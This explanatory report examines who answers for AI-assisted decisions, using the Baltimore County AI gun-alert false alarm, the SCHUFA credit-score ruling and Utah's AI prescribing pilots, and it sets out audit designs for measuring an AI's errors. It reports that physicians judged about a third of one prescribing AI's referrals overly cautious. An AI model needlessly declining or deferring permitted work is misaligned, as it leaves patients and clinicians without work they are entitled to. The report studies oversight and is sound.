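One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running. Headlines nevertheless blamed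 human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that they took more blame than their control over the plant justified. The reviewer who has 18 seconds per name is in a similar position, and so perhaps was the Meta employee who followed the AI agent's wrong advice.

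Critics of Matthias reply that no real gap exists, because whoever puts a system to work remains responsible for what it does. An employer is responsible for many staff mistakes it did not predict, and the same can hold for software. This reply is persuasive about the duties to explain an error, compensate the people it harmed and prevent the next one, all of which an organization can take on without being at fault. It is less persuasive about blame, because a bad approval may be nobody's fault if the security chief tested the tool, the manager allowed enough time and the reviewer checked the evidence.

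An organization needs someone with a duty to act, even if it has no one to blame. Calling "the deployer" responsible doesn't identify that person, because the deployer is a company with its own problem of many hands. The company has to name people before anything goes wrong.

### Does accountability make people check?

Naming who is responsible might also prevent errors if people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues tested accountability as a remedy with two groups of people in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996). In a larger follow-up experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with an imperfect computer aid, as in the team's 1999 study.

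The team varied what the students would have to justify afterward. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as response time, did not have the same effect. A SOC that wants to reduce automation bias is therefore using the wrong measure if it judges its analysts by tickets closed per shift.

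A later experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates had to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less accurate aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among participants who were held accountable. These experiments used student samples, and none lasted for months, as security work does.

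One study ran for ten months, though it was about forecasting. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their results, their reasoning process, both or neither. Those who answered for results became more accurate than those who answered for process, and their lead grew over time. Those who answered for process got better at sharing what they knew. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than the process group and shared their knowledge better than the results group.

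A reviewer who accepts a wrong "benign" verdict from the AI may never learn of the mistake, while an override that raises a false alarm is discovered within hours. If managers judged reviewers by the known outcomes of ordinary cases, reviewers would be safest agreeing with the AI. An organization can avoid this by measuring reviewers' accuracy on seeded cases, where the correct answer is already known, and judging each real decision by the evidence the reviewer checked.

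Holding reviewers accountable also doesn't give them more time or information. The students in the flight task had reliable instruments to check against the computer, whereas the payroll reviewer had 18 seconds. Threatening that reviewer with consequences would lead to anxiety or blanket denials, but not 200 proper checks. The manager has to be accountable for how much time the reviewer gets.

### The handovers in Baltimore County

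On October 20, 2025, police pointed guns at a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and handcuffed him. An AI system had flagged him as possibly holding a gun, but he had a bag of chips. A later lawsuit alleges that officers also handcuffed the three friends with him. Officials had canceled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

The system, made by Omnilert, searches the school district's camera footage for objects that look like firearms. Under the procedure in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's safety staff validate or cancel each alert and call the police only about validated ones. Principals and others also receive alerts, but only "for awareness purposes". According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, Omnilert's own monitoring staff had looked at the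 alert and forwarded it, an earlier check that the district's statement leaves out.

| Time | Who acted | What they did | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's software and monitoring staff | Flagged a possible gun and forwarded the alert | Images and video |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police liaison | Found no threat and canceled the alert | A cancellation message |
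| 7:17 | The principal | Viewed the original alert and contacted the school's police officer | A report of the alert (a screenshot, according to the lawsuit) |
| After 7:17 | The school's police officer | Called the local precinct because it was after school hours | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon |
| 7:23 | Patrol officers | Arrived at the school | – |

Some information was lost at each step. According to the district, the report that the patrol officers were answering mentioned neither the AI nor the cancellation. The software's guess had become a report of a person with a weapon, although nobody at the school had reported seeing one.

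The Baltimore Banner reported what the state's inspector general for education found about the principal's mistake. The principal opened the alert from a text message, then paused the video and enlarged it. Zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message, and the principal noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Since fewer than 1% of the alerts sent to the district had required a call to police, an unconfirmed alert was also weak evidence of a gun. (Matthews cautions that this doesn't make the other 99% errors, because some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.)

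This case differs from automation bias in a security operations center because the district's reviewers did their job and overrode the AI within two minutes. The AI's verdict still took effect through someone who had no formal authority to validate it. To work, an override has to reach everyone who can still act on the original verdict.

Afterward, the district and Omnilert both said the technology had worked as intended, The Baltimore Banner reported. That can be true of the software if it was meant to flag possible guns for people to check. The district's timeline highlighted the principal's call, while the inspector general criticized the procedures around it. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports a finding that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved. The inspector general found no racial bias in the system, but the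 student's grandfather disputes that finding.

The principal only partly fits Elish's crumple zone, because calling the district's safety office before the police would probably have prevented the armed response. The principal is still responsible, along with the people who designed the weak notification and left out the status check.

On November 17, 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. Their complaint, quoted in Griffith (2026), *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, accuses the schools of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The students seek damages and an order barring the system until the county and the school district have adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

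The Maryland lawsuit could help establish whether a vendor is liable when other people's actions come between its product and the harm. The students' lawyers must prove a direct link between the product and the harm. Law professor Michele Gilman says in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) that the actions of school officials and police "don't necessarily erase" Omnilert's own negligence. Another lawsuit, over a fatal school shooting in Nashville, accuses the company of failing to disclose how lighting, distance and camera placement limit detection. No court has yet found either set of allegations to be true.

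### When a score is the decision

The vendor in the payroll example could say that it only gives recommendations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made the same argument in a case that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked what data it held on her, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

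Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorizes or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the German court that referred the case feared a gap in protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, the credit agency SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

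The Court ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Michalsons. The Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling as applying even if people at the bank took part in the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court based its ruling on real rather than formal authority.

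The SCHUFA ruling applies to only some security decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. If an AI scores employees as possible insider threats and the company suspends nearly everyone with a high score, the situation closely resembles SCHUFA. Losing access to one shared folder probably isn't significant enough. The Court also didn't set a percentage for when a decision draws "strongly" on a score, so an organization can't pick a safe rate of agreement with the AI. Its own logs could serve as evidence of how much it relied on the AI.

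Article 22 does little about the wrong approval in the payroll example, because that decision favored the employee it concerned. The 3,000 colleagues have to rely on Article 5, which requires appropriate security for personal data and makes the "controller", here the employer, responsible for showing that it complied. The employer can't meet that duty by pointing to the reviewer or the AI.

### Other law as of December 2026

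Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think that the system presents a risk. The manager in the payroll example has little of that support if they don't have time to review the system's outputs.

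These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. An organization should check the current text of the Act before relying on these dates.

Most SOC tools probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Annex III includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but recital 55 excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behavior, so a tool that ranks employees by insider risk could be high-risk, while one that sorts malware alerts would not be. The classification of an access review tool depends on whether it assesses people's conduct or only their permissions.

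NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity, applies to many medium-sized and large organizations in sectors such as energy, health, banking and digital infrastructure. Article 20 requires their management bodies to approve and oversee the organization's cybersecurity measures and to take training. Management bodies can also be held liable for breaches, though the details of personal liability depend on national law. Under Article 21, the measures include access control, incident handling and supplier security, so a board can't treat the choice of a triage AI as a purely technical matter.

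A revised EU directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data without proving the maker was negligent, but they must show that the product was defective. The directive doesn't cover a company's own financial losses from a missed attack, which its contract with the vendor still governs.

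The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 addresses rubber-stamping by treating a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it. The United States has no comparable federal law on AI oversight, but a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires public companies to describe how their boards oversee cybersecurity risk and what part management plays. General negligence and civil rights law apply to individual harms, as in the Maryland lawsuit.

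### A responsibility record

An organization can settle many disputes about responsibility in advance by writing down who answers for what. Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix names one accountable person for each workflow, but the payroll error involved several duties. The record below divides those duties for an invented company that reviews access to its payroll system every quarter.

| Question | Entry |
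|---|---|
| What may the AI do? | Recommend "approve" or "deny" for 200 people. It can't change anyone's access |
| Who grants this authority? | The chief information security officer (CISO), under an access policy approved by the board. The grant expires after 12 months |
| Who reviews? | Two payroll team leads, with 100 names each. They answer for their accuracy on seeded cases and for recording what they checked |
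| Who answers for their workload? | The head of payroll, who must free 8 hours 20 minutes per lead (five minutes a name) or report how many names went unchecked |
| Who can suspend the AI? | The security manager on duty, without asking anyone. Only the CISO can restore it |
| Who passes on a changed decision? | The identity team, which confirms that every connected system has received it |
| What must the vendor disclose? | The data behind each verdict, how the tool treats missing data, separate rates of wrong approvals and wrong denials, the test conditions, known failures, and any model change 30 days ahead |
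| Who answers to people harmed? | The company, through its legal director |

The Baltimore case is the reason for the entry on changed decisions. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends that dispatch systems log cancellations automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. A SOC's software can similarly check a verdict's current status before isolating a machine or removing an account. An analyst who forwards a screenshot of an alert bypasses that check, so the procedure should require a link to the live case.

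The vendor's entry needs to be in the contract, because otherwise a customer usually can't force the vendor to reveal error rates. Disclosure also moves responsibility to the customer. Once the vendor has said that its tool ignores job changes, a CISO who deploys it without another check has accepted that weakness.

With this record, the company can trace the wrong payroll approval to specific failures:

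- The team lead answers for it if the screen showed the employee's move to marketing and there was time to read it.
- The head of payroll answers if the lead had one hour and nobody reported the unchecked names.
- The CISO answers if the company knew that the tool ignored job changes and added no other check.
- The vendor answers if it had told the company that the tool checked them.

Several of these can be true at once, and one person's failure doesn't excuse another's. In every case, the company has to answer to the 3,000 employees.

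Each entry in the record needs evidence. In Baltimore County, officials told the inspector general that administrators had received in-person training, but investigators couldn't confirm it because they received no attendance logs. Security Management's *The Authority Gap* recommends logging an AI's reasoning, partly to create "a legal safe harbor for security directors". Neither the GDPR nor NIS2 offers such protection for keeping a log, and a model's written reasoning may not match what produced its verdict. A log would be better evidence if it recorded which records the AI retrieved, what the reviewer opened and how much time the reviewer had. This applies even when the log shows that the head of payroll was at fault.

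## Auditing decisions left to the AI

Nobody complains about an attack that the AI closed as benign, or about access that a former payroll employee should have lost. An organization has to look for these errors.

Utah has faced the same problem in medicine. The state lets a few companies test AI systems that renew or prescribe medication, and one of them, Doctronic, began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. About three months later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. That is weak evidence of safety, because a patient whose renewal should have waited for a blood test might feel fine for months. The office also had better evidence from Doctronic's analyses of cases in which its AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed.

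### What each record has to hold

An auditor who re-examines a decision weeks later needs to see what the AI saw at the time. For the payroll employee's sign-in from Lisbon, an adequate record might look like this:

| Item | Entry (invented) | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Copies of the alert, the sign-in log and the two-factor record | Whether the evidence supported the verdict |
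| Failed searches | Mailbox log: server error | What the AI decided without |
| Verdict | Benign, 99% confidence | What to compare with the right answer |
| Version | Model, instructions and settings in use that night | Which other decisions may share the fault |
| Reviewer's action | Accepted; opened the sign-in log only | Whether anyone could have caught the error |
| Reviewer's time | 14 seconds | Whether there was time for a check |
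| Chance of audit | 1 in 200 | How many similar cases this one represents |

The inputs should be saved as copies rather than links, because many organizations delete logs after a few weeks. The copies should also be stored outside the AI product. Removing Microsoft's Access Review Agent, which the company withdrew in March 2026, also deleted the agent's activity history and metrics. A customer who removed the agent because they doubted its advice would have lost part of the evidence for judging that advice.

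### Four ways to look for errors

With good records, an organization can look for errors in four ways, and each leaves a different gap.

| Design | What it measures | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Re-examine a random sample of closed cases | How many closed cases are wrong | Much about rare errors, unless the sample is huge |
| Have a second person judge cases blind, without the verdict | How often a fresh judgment differs | Who was right, or what both missed |
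| Plant seeded cases with known answers | How many planted errors the AI or the reviewer catches | Performance on kinds of error nobody thought to plant |
| Handle a random share of cases without the AI | What the AI changes overall | The true error rate, since people err too |

### What a clean sample proves

If auditors check n randomly chosen closures by the AI and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because, if a share p of the AI's closures is wrong, the chance that all n are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

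| Cases checked, all correct | Error rate could still be | Errors that would mean in 50,000 closures | Chance of finding an error if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 500 | 26% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 300 | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 95% |

If auditors check 300 closures and find nothing wrong, there could still be 500 missed attacks, though a manager may take the result to mean that there are none. An organization should therefore decide what error rate it could tolerate, then divide three by that rate to get the number of cases to check.

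The rule assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. If the auditor catches only a share c of them, the limit on the error rate rises to 3 / (c × n). The phishing analysts who worked without AI had a catch rate of 83%, which would put the limit at 1.2% after 300 clean cases. Those who saw the AI's wrong "benign" verdict had a catch rate of 54%, which would raise it to 1.9%.

Random re-examination is less effective the rarer attacks are. If one alert in 10,000 at a SOC comes from an attack and the AI closes every alert, a random sample of 300 closures would contain a missed attack only 3% of the time. An AI that catches nothing would therefore almost always pass the audit. The method works much better on reported phishing emails. In the earlier example with 1,000 reports, 24 of the 880 emails that the AI called benign were attacks, so a sample of 300 would contain about eight.

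### Sampling risky cases more heavily

Auditors can check more of the cases where an error would do the most damage, as long as they correct for this when they add up the results, by counting each error as one divided by the chance that its case would be picked. For example, if a SOC has closed 50,000 alerts, auditors could check a larger share of the 10,000 that involved administrators, payment systems or other high-risk targets.

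| | Closed | Share checked | Cases checked | Missed attacks found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 2 | 2 / 0.1 = 20 |
| Other | 40,000 | 0.5% | 200 | 1 | 1 / 0.005 = 200 |
| All | 50,000 | | 1,200 | 3 | 220 |

Somebody who ignored the weights would divide three errors by 1,200 cases, get 0.25%, and estimate 125 missed attacks instead of 220.

The estimate of 220 is very rough because 200 of it comes from a single case. One error in a sample of 200 is compatible with anything from about five to 1,100 errors among the 40,000 lower-risk alerts. If the auditors had missed that case, the estimate would have been 20, though the upper limit from the rule of three would still have been 600 errors in the lower-risk group. An organization that wants a reliable total needs to check more lower-risk alerts, even though most will be dull. These 1,200 checks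 already take 100 hours at five minutes each.

The total also gives the AI's catch rate. If the AI escalated 880 real attacks over the same period and missed 220, it caught 80%. The uncertainty in the lower-risk group alone means the true catch rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person judges the case from the evidence without seeing the AI's verdict, its summary or the first reviewer's decision. The audit pile should include escalated cases as well as ones the AI closed. Otherwise, even with the verdict field hidden, the auditor will soon work out that the AI called every case benign.

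A disagreement shows that somebody is wrong but not who, so a third person has to settle it, preferably using facts learned later. For the Lisbon sign-in, the employee could say whether she was there.

Auditors can also use the two independent judgments to estimate how many attacks both the AI and the reviewers missed. Biologists count fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and checking how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Suppose that in one mixed sample the AI flagged 40 real attacks and the blind reviewers flagged 30, with 24 on both lists. The reviewers caught 24 of the AI's 40, or 60%. If they also caught 60% of all the attacks, there were 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46 different attacks, so about four escaped both, and the AI caught 40 of 50, or 80%.

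The calculation assumes that an attack the AI misses is no harder for people to spot than one it catches. In practice a well-disguised attack will often fool both, so the real number of missed attacks is probably higher.

### Seeded cases and the airport precedent

Airports have planted test cases among real ones for more than 20 years. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the projection. Maguire and Dunn's early evaluation for the US Federal Aviation Administration tested projection on a scanner that already detected explosives automatically, which put the screener in a position close to that of an analyst who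 works with an AI.

The practice spread before anyone had shown convincingly that the scores were a good measure of screeners' performance. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more real ones. A score one standard deviation above average was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a typical screener's chance of passing from about 79% to 85%.

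Screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real ones. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on projections shouldn't be expected to find 90% of actual threats. Seeded cases are therefore better for comparing people, or one quarter with the next, than for estimating how many real attacks get through.

Judging an individual takes many seeds. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill and not luck. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person. A standard formula predicts the effect of using k times as many cases:

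new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the old reliability. Doubling 100 cases to 200 raises it from 0.70 to 0.82. An earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, likewise recommends pooling data and drawing on a large, representative library of threats.

At the airport's rate of 2.9%, an analyst who handles 40 alerts a day would see about 100 seeded cases in four months. A payroll team lead who reviews 100 names a quarter would need more than eight years to see that many. An organization can hold that lead accountable for obvious lapses, but to judge accuracy it has to pool the seeded cases from all its access reviewers or run a separate test with many more cases.

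Small samples also limit conclusions about a team. If reviewers catch 22 of 40 seeded cases, their score is 55%, but their true catch rate could be from about 40% to 69%. A rise to 28 of 40 the next quarter could easily be due to chance. With 160 seeded cases, the margin of error shrinks to about plus or minus eight percentage points.

The organizer also has to decide whether a seed should test the AI or the reviewer. A simulated attack sent through the normal process tests the AI. If the AI catches it, nobody learns whether the reviewer would have caught a mistake. To test the reviewer, the organizer has to attach a wrong verdict, as Bono did in Microsoft's phishing trial. He also made sure that the false explanation didn't obviously conflict with the email, which would have given the error away.

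Test cases planted in a live system need safeguards. If a reviewer approves a planted access request, the software must record the decision without granting access. If an analyst escalates a planted attack, someone has to stop the response before it takes a server offline.

Projection also helps because people tend to overlook things they rarely encounter. An analyst who never sees a wrong "benign" verdict will stop expecting one, and regular seeds remind the analyst that verdicts can be wrong. But Buser and colleagues point out that screeners who meet threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no projection. They recommend keeping covert tests as well, which also cover bag searches and pat-downs. The equivalent for a SOC is a staged intrusion that leaves traces in the real logs, to test detection, triage and response together.

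### A share handled without the AI

None of these checks shows how well the organization would do without the AI. To measure that, the organization can have software send a random share of cases to analysts who see no verdict, summary or ranking from the AI. If staff chose the cases, they would keep the easy ones for one group. Independent graders then need to establish the right answers for both groups, because analysts who work without the AI also make mistakes.

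Bono's phishing trial included a group that got the AI's ordering without its verdicts, which let him separate two effects of the product. He attributed about 83% of the productivity gain to cutting the queue down to the emails that the AI called malicious, and 17% to analysts' use of its verdicts and explanations. An organization that found the same might keep the sorting and hide the verdicts.

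A comparison group needs enough attacks to give a reliable catch rate. If employees report 1,000 emails a week and 120 are malicious, a 5% share contains about six attacks a week, or 312 a year, which is enough to measure a catch rate of around 80% to within four or five points. In the SOC with 10,000 alerts and one attack a day, a 2% share contains 200 alerts a day but only one attack about every 50 days. That is about seven attacks a year, far too few to compare catch rates, though the group could still be used to compare speed and false alarms.

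### Utah's staged pilots

Utah's prescribing pilots show how an organization can hand over decisions in stages and collect evidence at each one. The newest, run by Nolla Health, lets an AI prescribe creams and other topical treatments for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions alone and a physician reviews them afterward each day. In the third, physicians review a sample each week.

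If the first 100 cases are all correct, the AI's error rate could be as high as 3%. An AI that is wrong in 1% of cases would have a 37% chance of getting through this stage without an error. If there are no errors for 500 patients, the upper limit falls to 0.6%, or 60 wrong prescriptions in 10,000.

That may be good enough for acne cream, because the AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance and the pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne. An organization that used the same numbers for administrator rights would accept up to six wrong grants in every 1,000, and just one can expose the whole company. It should copy the stages but calculate its own numbers.

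A stage with no disagreements between clinicians and the AI is unlikely. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier use. If they disagree with 4%, the first 100 patients will produce about four disagreements, and the chance of none is under 2%. The plan therefore needs a limit on how many disagreements are acceptable.

In another pilot, the company Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric medication. The AI must agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still pass about 13% of the time, while one with an acceptable rate of 1.5% would fail about a third of the time. A larger first stage would make both errors less likely but take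 more of physicians' time.

The first real results come from five months of Doctronic's pilot. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. A pooled agreement rate of about 85% would hide the fact that most disagreements were over the AI being too cautious. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sensibly requires separate rates for approvals and denials.

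The score rose from 91% to 97% after a second physician reviewed the 9% of renewals that the first had questioned and accepted about two-thirds of them. This procedure can only raise the score, because a renewal counted as appropriate if either physician accepted it. If the second physician had also reviewed some of the 91%, they might have questioned a few of those.

According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. If two competent people disagree on several cases in 100, an audit can't measure an AI's error rate of 0.6% by counting one reviewer's disagreements with it. Most of the apparent errors would be differences of opinion, and somebody would have to settle each one.

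The later stages of the Doctronic pilot are less certain. Under the draft agreement, physicians review every renewal for 1,000 more patients after the AI starts to act alone, and then 5 to 10% of renewals each month. But Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase. If that applies to the same 1,000 patients, the review would cover only 100 of them. Even if it found no errors, the error rate could be as high as 3%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 were checked.

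Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects that in such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Whether this matters depends on how soon the remaining checks would reveal a change in the AI's performance. If physicians review 20 cases a week and the AI's error rate jumps to 5%, they have a 64% chance of seeing an error in the first week. If the rate rises only to 2%, the chance is 33% in the first week and about 80% within four. At a 2% error rate, a SOC that closes 10,000 alerts a week could make 200 mistakes a week in the meantime, so it would want a larger sample than a clinic with 50 patients.

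### How audits go wrong

Showing the auditor the AI's verdict is the easiest way to spoil an audit, and it lowered the catch rate in the phishing trial. Utah's physicians had a related problem because they judged whether a renewal was appropriate from information the AI had gathered, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They could ask for more information, and did in 9% of cases, but the file would not show them which questions the AI had failed to ask the patient. For the same reason, a security auditor should be able to run new searches.

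Auditors can also have an interest in the result. Doctronic's own physicians supplied its figures, although the state has since started an independent review. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lets the company give de-identified patient data to outside auditors vetted by the state. A company that buys a security AI can ask its vendor for a similar right of access.

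A language model used as an auditor can read every case, and Doctronic's plan includes having one review all patient interactions. But an auditor that resembles the AI it is checking is likely to repeat some of its mistakes. In Tsegai and colleagues' triage test, for example, all five ordinary approaches dismissed the same 26 attack alerts.

A model judge is still useful for picking out suspicious cases for people to examine, but it can't establish the error rate alone, however many cases it reads. If it passes 49,000 closures and people find no errors in a random 300 of them, up to 1%, or 490, could still be wrong.

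Seeded cases fail when they look like tests. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners considered about a third of projected images unrealistic. A planted alert can be just as obvious if it arrives exactly on the hour, names an employee who doesn't exist, or describes network traffic that isn't in the logs. Reviewers will catch it, and the organization will overestimate how well they do on real work.

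Repetition has a similar effect. At the European airport, screeners' scores rose over the four years until many were close to the maximum. The data can't show whether the screeners became more skilled or remembered the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more, starting with the easiest, once the average score approaches 90%.

An AI can become tuned to its test cases too, if the organization uses them to improve it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications after physicians have found it too cautious. It is reasonable to use audited cases this way, but the organization can't then use the same cases to test whether the change worked. Suppose an AI gets 20 of 200 audited cases wrong and the vendor adjusts it until it gets all 200 right. The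 rule of three would normally put the error rate below 1.5%, but it doesn't apply here because the 200 are no longer a random sample of cases new to the AI. The organization needs a second set of cases that it never shares with the vendor or the people who write the AI's instructions.

The adjusted AI is also a different system from the one that produced the earlier results. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after its adoption with less scrutiny than it first received, TechTarget reports. If Nolla replaced its model after 500 clean cases, there would be no evidence yet for the new one. An organization can rerun its private test set on the day of the change, but it should return to checking every case until the new version has its own track record.

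## Withdrawing the AI's authority after an error

Suppose the payroll employee whose account signed in from Lisbon tells her employer on June 1 that she has never been there. An intruder has been forwarding her mail for weeks. The AI closed the alert as benign after its search of the mailbox log failed, and an engineer suspects that an update the vendor installed on May 1 caused the error. Because an AI tends to repeat an error on similar cases, it has probably closed other alerts wrongly too.

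The organization should respond in this order:

1. Staff contain the harm. They lock the account, delete the forwarding rule and stop the automatic deletion of old logs, which they will need later.
2. The security manager on duty suspends the AI's authority for that kind of case only. Sign-in alerts with a failed mailbox search go to analysts, and the AI goes on closing the rest.
3. An engineer looks for the cause by rerunning the alert on the old and new versions, with and without the mailbox log.
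4. Analysts carry out a look-back review, which means they re-examine past decisions that the same fault may have affected.
5. The security chief sets the conditions for restoring the AI's authority.

The organization suspends the AI's authority before looking for the cause of the error because staff can redirect alerts within minutes, while finding the fault may take days. The suspended AI can keep producing verdicts that analysts don't see, so the organization can later compare those verdicts with the analysts' decisions.

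Standard security guidance offers little help with this. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST, notes that the agency's incident-response guide doesn't assume defenders use AI. In other slides, NIST lists AI malfunctions as incidents and asks whether existing guidance is enough. Health services have more experience because they sometimes discover that a faulty machine or an incompetent clinician has affected hundreds of patients.

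### Finding the other wrong decisions

The *Guideline for Conducting a Look-back Review* (2022), from Ireland's public health service, the HSE, describes how to find and help people who were harmed. It requires a separate review of what caused the problem. Managers should start a look-back only if people were exposed to a hazard and something can still be done for them, because the work is expensive and can take staff away from current patients. A missed attack usually meets both conditions, since the organization can still remove the intruder.

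The HSE guideline allows five working days to convene the team in charge, which is far too slow for a SOC with an intruder in its systems. Other parts of the guideline transfer well to a SOC. It bars anyone directly involved in the original event from that team, and it lets managers have a sample of records checked before they commit to a full review.

An organization can use four boundaries to decide which cases to include.

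| Boundary | Where to find it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version saved with each decision | A vendor may install an update gradually, so both versions run for a while |
| Change to a prompt or rule | The dated log of edits | The fault may be older than the edit that exposed it |
| Data outage | Records of failed and empty searches | A search can return partial data without reporting an error |
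| Case pattern | Features that the known errors share | One known error fits many possible patterns |

Knowing when a fault occurred and which kinds of messages it affected can narrow the search for an AI's errors. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that a machine-learning model in Microsoft's email service flagged legitimate messages between April 22 and April 24, 2025, particularly ones with links to Adobe. Anyone looking for lost mail could start with messages from those 50 hours that contained such links. In an earlier case, reported by CyberTalk (2021), Microsoft reversed a faulty change and then reprocessed the emails that it had sent to junk folders. Such errors are comparatively easy to discover because people notice when mail is missing.

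In the Lisbon example, the AI has closed 40,000 alerts since May 1. Rechecking them all at ten minutes each would take about 6,700 hours. But only 1,200 are sign-in alerts with a failed mailbox search, and rechecking those would take 200 hours. A team that can spare 30 hours a day would need about a week for those, so it should start with the accounts that can reach the most important systems. The split below is invented.

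| Most important system the account can reach | Alerts | Hours | Finished on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments or administration | 60 | 10 | Day 1 |
| Personal data | 240 | 40 | Day 2 |
| Ordinary office systems | 600 | 100 | Day 5 |
| Test systems | 300 | 50 | Day 7 |

In random order, about half of the 60 most dangerous alerts would still be waiting after three days.

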